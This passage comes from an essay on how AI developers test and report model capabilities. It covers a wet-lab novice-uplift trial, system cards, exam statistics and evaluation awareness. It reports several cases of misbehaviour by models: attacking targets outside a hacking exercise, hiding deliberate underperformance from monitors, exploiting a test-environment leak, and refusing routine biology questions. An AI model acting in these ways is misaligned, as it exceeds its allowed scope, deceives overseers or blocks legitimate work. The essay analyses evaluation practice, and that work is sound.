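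The trial tested whether the knowledge in these models helped beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Their research group, Active Site, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The group gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

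The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Each task had a goal but no instructions, and participants could attempt it as often as they liked.

The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last weeks. The researchers had picked these models partly for their VCT scores.

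The main measure was success at all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the data are compatible with an AI-group rate of about 2% to 17%.

AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group than in the internet group. In an analysis planned after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical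 task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time.

### Where the knowledge stopped

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports another trial, in which beginners took computer-based biology tests, including VCT, with or without AI. AI access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. Beginners with AI often approached or passed the experts' scores. On a longer virology task, however, they did no better than beginners without it.

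So it is much easier to get exam answers from a model than to get an experiment working with its help. Part of the gap came from the participants' manual skill and ability to judge cells by eye. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. The models also made mistakes. In the DNA task, people with AI sent in their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Beginners may not have known enough to notice these errors. Users in the Oxford experiment with medical chatbots also had trouble picking out the good advice.

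People who used the models heavily also did no better at growing cells than people who used them little. Four in ten users never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment.

### Did the exam exaggerate the danger?

On one reading, VCT made the models look more dangerous than they were. Hendrycks and Hiscott had argued that public models raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude" because they give hundreds of millions of people access to skills held by a few hundred virologists. That argument assumes that users gain the skill the model shows on the test, which mostly didn't happen in the trial. Experts and top forecasters had made a similar mistake before the trial, when they expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. METR's essayist, who helped run the trial, concludes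 that the risk from AI at that time was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and did not ask participants to combine the steps into one project.

The other reading emphasises the harm that could follow from underestimating the risk. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that it was not acceptable to wait and see whether an attack happened before deciding on safeguards. Safeguards can take months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to show danger will have none ready. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, praised OpenAI's decision for this reason in *Risky Business*. Supporters of this reading can add that eight weeks is a short time, that determined people would practise more with the models than the students did, and that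 the interval includes the possibility that AI more than doubles the success rate. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

I think the first reading is right about the exam and the second is right about the decision. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't give beginners an enormous benefit. It doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to act, because neither had claimed to know that its model was dangerous. Anthropic had said that it might lower the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. A company can lower protections at any time, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded the weights.

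However, a developer that tightens its filters after every uncertain result will block a lot of ordinary science. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused more than half the questions on a test of methods that any molecular biology laboratory uses.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. They thought beginners' lack of skill was only one of the obstacles to an attack. Their estimates of the risk moved closer together after they saw the completed trial's results and one another's forecasts.

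The METR essay proposes running trials like this about twice a year and using benchmarks for the models released in between. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $400,000 to create VCT. Four leading models came out while the trial was running.

### From beginners to experts

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its strongest models as able to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. At the next level, CB-2, a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 puts the model below CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also says that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also put Mythos 5.1 below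 CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra at its High level.

VCT is still in use, but the claims based on it are more modest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results on the text-only questions and states that the test measures relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

A test of knowledge is even less suited to the CB-2 question, because experts already have much of the knowledge and need help with unsolved problems. Anthropic has therefore begun running trials with experts. In a 2026 trial for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though graders found none of the plans fully workable.

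That study used a newer model and more relevant participants than the Active Site trial, but the biologists did only written work. A laboratory trial with experts would be much harder to run. According to a METR essay, teams of experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define in novel research than in following an established procedure.

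## Technical reports and system cards: how developers tell outsiders what a model can do

In the earlier cases, developers usually reported scores in a technical report, a system card or a launch post. A technical report describes a model and its test results, while a system card focuses on risks, safety tests and safeguards. But developers use the names loosely, and a system card now often contains much of what outsiders know about a new model's abilities.

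### From two pages to 319

The system card descends from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted a short record to accompany any trained model, about a page or two long according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). A model card had nine parts, including intended use, evaluation data and caveats.

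"Model Cards for Model Reporting" used two examples, a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that rates how toxic an online comment is. A model card suits a program with one job because it can report how often the program is right, overall and for different groups of people. A language model has many uses, so its developer first has to decide which ones to measure, and for a year or two human exams were a convenient choice.

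Mitchell and colleagues expected developers, users and policymakers to read model cards. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs. The length of the cards has made this worse. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, is 319 pages long. Most people who use the model will only see the launch post, a news story or a summary by one of the few bloggers who read each card.

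### How the exams disappeared

Five documents show how the presentation of capability changed:

| Document | Exams written for people | Comparison with people | Error bars | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 report, March 2023 | 34 results | percentiles | none for exams | string search, exam by exam |
| Claude 3 model card, March 2024 | LSAT, GRE, bar exam (multiple choice), AMC | none for these exams | none for exams | no check given for exams |
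| Llama 3 paper, July 2024 | LSAT, SAT, GMAT, GRE, AP | none for these exams | 95% intervals | string search on other benchmarks |
| GPT-4.5 system card, February 2025 | job interview questions and hacking contests | on some tests | on some tests | some unpublished questions |
| GPT-6 Astra system card, September 2026 | none as a headline result | on some tests | on some tests | newer questions, and a warning about one score |

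Anthropic published a table comparing Claude 3's exam results with those OpenAI had published for GPT-4. The largest Claude 3 model scored 85% on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, compared with 75.7% for GPT-4, and 161 on the LSAT, compared with 163. The table did not include percentiles. The two companies also ran the exams differently. Anthropic averaged its LSAT score over three papers, while OpenAI used one. On the AMC contests, Anthropic took five answers to every question because the results varied so much, while OpenAI ran each paper once.

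Meta's Llama 3 paper is the most careful of the three on chance. It gives a 95% confidence interval for each exam, from the formula

S ± 1.96 × √(S(1 − S) / N)

where S is the share of questions answered correctly and N the number of questions. The largest model got 96% on the quantitative part of the GMAT, the business school admissions test, with an interval of plus or minus 7.7 points. The interval is wide because 96% meant 24 questions out of 25. Meta also searched its training data for strings of eight tokens from various benchmarks, and on that test almost all of AGIEval, the benchmark made from real exams, counted as contaminated. Xu and colleagues, who required much longer matches, never found more than 4% of it in web text. The training data differed, but so did the definition of a match, so a statement that a developer "checked for contamination" means little without the method.

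By February 2025, OpenAI was dividing test results between two documents. For GPT-4.5, the launch post contained scores on academic tests such as the AIME, and the system card contained results from risk-related tests. These included troubleshooting laboratory protocols, hacking contests at high school, college and professional level, and questions from OpenAI's research engineer interviews.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still uses academic questions, but mostly to test other abilities. In one test, OpenAI gave the model questions from Humanity's Last Exam and two other benchmarks and told it to follow an odd rule in its visible reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, to measure how well it controlled that reasoning. In another, Astra had five hours to train a small model to do better on benchmarks such as the 2025 AIME.

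The launch posts changed as well. OpenAI led its announcement of GPT-6 Astra with results in research mathematics, interactive puzzles, hacking and computer use. Anthropic's post for Claude Fable 5.2 includes both Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index.

Most of the newer tests measure something closer to what people want to know, but their scores are harder to interpret. Almost everyone in America has some idea of what 700 on SAT Math means. Far fewer would understand the 0.528 that Astra's card reports for predicting whether variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will package properly. OpenAI makes that number usable by adding that a simple baseline scores 0.288 and that its provisional threshold for concern is 0.600. A human result can help just as much. On a test of speeding up the training of a small language model, 100% would mean training in zero time, and the best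 human solution scores 72.38%. Without this explanation, a reader would take 72% for a mediocre score.

### Eighty against eighty-three

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of those an examiner might have asked, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. A rival model scores 83. The standard error of the gap between them is

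√(0.040² + 0.038²) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 points, nearly twice the gap itself. If the two models were equally good, the rival would still come out at least 3 points ahead about three times in ten. The examiner would need about 1,300 questions before a 3-point lead was twice its standard error.

This treats the models as if they had taken different exams. If they answered the same questions, we can learn more from the ones on which they disagree. If they disagree on only five questions and the rival is right on four, the standard error is 2.2 points. If they disagree on 25 and the rival is right on 14, it is 5.0 points. Both cases can produce scores of 80 and 83, so the totals alone don't show which one occurred. Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended in 2024 that developers report such paired comparisons.

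The gap between Claude 3 and GPT-4 on the 200 bar exam questions was 9.3 points, with a standard error of about 4 points. Luck alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large, though different prompts could account for some of it.

Many newer tests are smaller than the bar exam. One part of Astra's card measures whether the model can find 41 real bugs that had held up OpenAI's researchers for hours or days. OpenAI reports a score of 78.05%, or 32 bugs out of 41. The formula above gives a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 91%, so the two decimal places imply more precision than the test has. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI introduced an exploratory test of whether a model can predict the outcome of a biology experiment. According to the card, as quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. Unpublished results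 are the best protection against contamination, but they are scarce, so tests that rely on them are small and their scores less precise.

Error bars also don't capture every source of error. OpenAI explained in early 2025 that it calculated its intervals by resampling a model's attempts while treating the questions as fixed, and acknowledged that this can understate the uncertainty on very small tests. Intervals don't account for mistakes in the set-up either. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions nineteen days after publishing the model's card because it had misconfigured the test.

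### Five attempts and a calculator

OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave three AIME scores: 74% for single attempts, 83% for a majority vote, and 93% when a learned scoring program picked the best of 1,000 attempts. OpenAI reported all three honestly, and a headline writer could choose any of them.

Tools have a similar effect. The AIME forbids calculators. According to OpenAI, its small model o4-mini scored 92.7% on the 2025 contest without tools and 99.5% when it could write and run programs, cutting its errors by more than 90%. OpenAI warned readers not to compare the higher figure with scores from models without tools.

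Giving credit for the best of several attempts can change a score even more. A hacking test in Astra's card, ExploitBench, consists of 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any one of them ends in complete control. If a model succeeded on a fifth of its attempts, independently each time, it would earn full credit on

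1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

of the flaws. This is a sensible rule for an attack, since an attacker needs to succeed only once, but it would be a poor one for choosing an assistant whose work nobody checks.

When the model has to defend itself, repeated attempts work against it. Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in web pages and similar material. Again assuming independence, an attacker who tried 300 times would have a 47% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9979³⁰⁰). OpenAI's test of longer conversations with a determined attacker accounts for this by passing the model only if it avoids unsafe help on every attempt.

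OpenAI reported in its launch post that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but warned in the system card that contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different known flaw, and used that to take control. OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor.

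Different parts of one document can also describe different set-ups. In an update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it measures capability at the highest reasoning effort, to find an upper bound, and safety at the lowest, because most people use the model that way. Both choices suit their purposes, but the combined scores don't describe the model as any one user runs it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a reader has to check which version produced a score in biology or hacking. Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. SecureBio's figures in Astra's card leave out the questions that a model refuses. If a model refused half of a test and got 58% of the rest right, it would score 58% by this method, but 29% if refusals counted as wrong.

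### What people hear

The phrase "top 10% of test-takers" doesn't specify whom the model outscored. On the bar exam, that group probably included many people who had already failed once. Most readers will also assume, without noticing, that the model has the other abilities that usually come with a high score in people.

In 2024, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people generalise from one answer to another. They showed people how a model or a person had answered one question and asked whether they expected the same model or person to answer another correctly. They collected nearly 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks and used them to estimate which questions people would trust a model with. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because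 strong answers had led people to expect correct answers where the models were still weak. The study used single answers, not percentiles, but a percentile encourages the same kind of generalisation and carries more authority.

The term "PhD-level" comes from a narrow comparison. When OpenAI launched o1, it reported that the model scored about 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, while experts with doctorates scored 69.7%. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman dropped that qualification and compared using the model to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. GPQA's questions have known answers, so they don't test the ability to do original research, which a doctorate certifies.

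The newest phrases compare models' output with professional work. One heading in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is "Professional outputs that match industry standards". But GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet Epoch AI's standard for its own staff on any of the tasks that Hong graded. Epoch is one demanding employer, and OpenAI may have had other work in mind. Still, "industry standards" is also a norm group, so readers need to know which industry it refers to and who judged the work.

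### When the model recognises the test

*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) described how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often realised it was being tested. The model told the researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. Since then, developers have tried to measure how often models recognise tests, mostly by having a second model read the reasoning the first one writes before it answers.

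Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. At a high reasoning-effort setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the highest setting. Astra seldom misbehaved in these tests, but Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because Astra showed this awareness so often and the testing time was so short.

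Recognizing a test can also distort the result in the opposite direction. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It also frequently considered that everything might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. The institute had not yet determined whether Astra attacked only when it knew the targets were fake, which would make the result much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

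Developers can reduce the problem by making tests out of real work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. It received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, against 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap stayed about as large when OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned being tested, which suggests that awareness does not explain the improvement. This check can't exclude tasks where a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

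*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists further signs of evaluation awareness among the main findings of the next system card. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was already aware of tests without mentioning it, and suspects later models will be aware all the time.

Whether a model knows it is being tested hardly matters for an ordinary exam, since students know the SAT is a test and nobody thinks less of their scores. It matters for tests of behaviour, which are meant to show what the model does when it thinks nobody is checking. It also matters for capability tests on which a low score is meant to reassure, such as those in biology. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without its monitors noticing. That doesn't show that Astra habitually underperforms, but a low score on a dangerous skill now needs more supporting evidence than it did in 2023.

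OpenAI suggests treating a test that a model recognises in this way much like a contaminated one. This makes sense because in both cases the score may be accurate but not measure what it is meant to measure. Clues can also come from the test's software. In one biology test, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some early versions of Astra worked out that there was only one, because a setting in the test environment contained the words "single_true". If only the exact answer counts, guessing among all combinations of the five gives a 3% chance of success (1 in 32), and knowing that only one protein binds raises it to 20%. OpenAI's threshold for concern had been 30%. OpenAI noticed the leak by reading transcripts, disclosed it and retired the test.

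### A checklist and a second pair of eyes

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is the most detailed attempt so far to specify what a system card should contain, at least for tests of chemical and biological risk. Three lead authors separately expanded an earlier checklist with faults they had noticed in recent reports, and outside specialists reviewed the result. The standard covers how a test relates to a real threat, how its makers built and graded it, how the developer elicited the model's ability, how people performed on it and what the developer concluded. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

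*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied these criteria to three reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard, to find changes that would help readers. It argues that more detail would let a wider range of experts check the methods and suggest better ones.

By the same criteria, Astra's card reports several biology tests well. For the one on virus shells, it gives the number of examples the model received, the tools it had, the score of a simple alternative and the threshold. For three newer tests, OpenAI admits that setting a threshold was difficult and says it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also shows readers which tests informed a decision by separating them from "additional informational assessments".

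A checklist rewards disclosure, however, even when the test being disclosed is badly designed. In 2025, Andrew Bean, who led the Oxford experiment on medical chatbots, and a large group of reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks. Only 16% used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty when comparing models. Developers who copy scores without these checks into a system card usually don't add them.

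Outside evaluators can catch problems that no amount of careful writing would reveal. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes what happened before that model's release:

- **26 October:** SecureBio received access.
- **30 October:** It delivered preliminary findings. With the separate filtering software switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders.
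- **6 November:** OpenAI supplied updated versions. The updated model refused every such request.
- **13 November:** SecureBio delivered its final report.
- **17 November:** OpenAI released the model.

The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault might never have reached the public. But SecureBio found it within four days, and OpenAI fixed it. The developer still decides which outsiders get access and for how long. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and could see the model's reasoning for only two of them.

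### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and lets developers remove material to protect trade secrets or public safety. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

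Neither law requires error bars, human baselines or the number of attempts. A developer could satisfy California's requirement by stating in one sentence that the model scored 0.42 on a named test and fell below the company's threshold. The ban on misleading statements would prohibit a false score, but probably not an uninformative one.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring results that outsiders can interpret. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must send the EU's AI Office a report that includes, for each relevant test, at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. A few such examples would probably have exposed some of the faults described above, such as a model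 exploiting a flaw it remembered instead of the one in the question. However, the code asks companies to publish only a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to deal with the risk.

### Why developers hold back

In 2023, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its technical report, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The competitive concern is real, since a rival can learn from a description of what worked. Safety is the stronger reason in some cases. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, and OpenAI withheld the products' names because the flaws might still be unpatched. Developers also have a reason to withhold test questions, since published questions can end up in the next model's training data.

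A third reason is speed, though developers mention it less. They now release models within weeks of each other and have to produce and write up hundreds of results before each launch. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model but published its model card only weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version. Haste also produces errors. Two days after publishing its card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected several labels and the effort setting reported for the model's best score at running a simulated business, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Publishing corrections is a good habit, but most news stories will have used the first version.

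Critics accept some of this and object to the rest. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* calls OpenAI's card for that model a light read by his standards and complains that it lacks a lot of what Anthropic includes. Longer cards are not always better, since readers can miss a weak result in a 319-page card as easily as one left out of a short card. The stronger criticism concerns facts that developers could share without harm. The number of questions, the number of attempts, the tools allowed and a confidence interval fit on one line under a chart, and they would not help a rival or an attacker.
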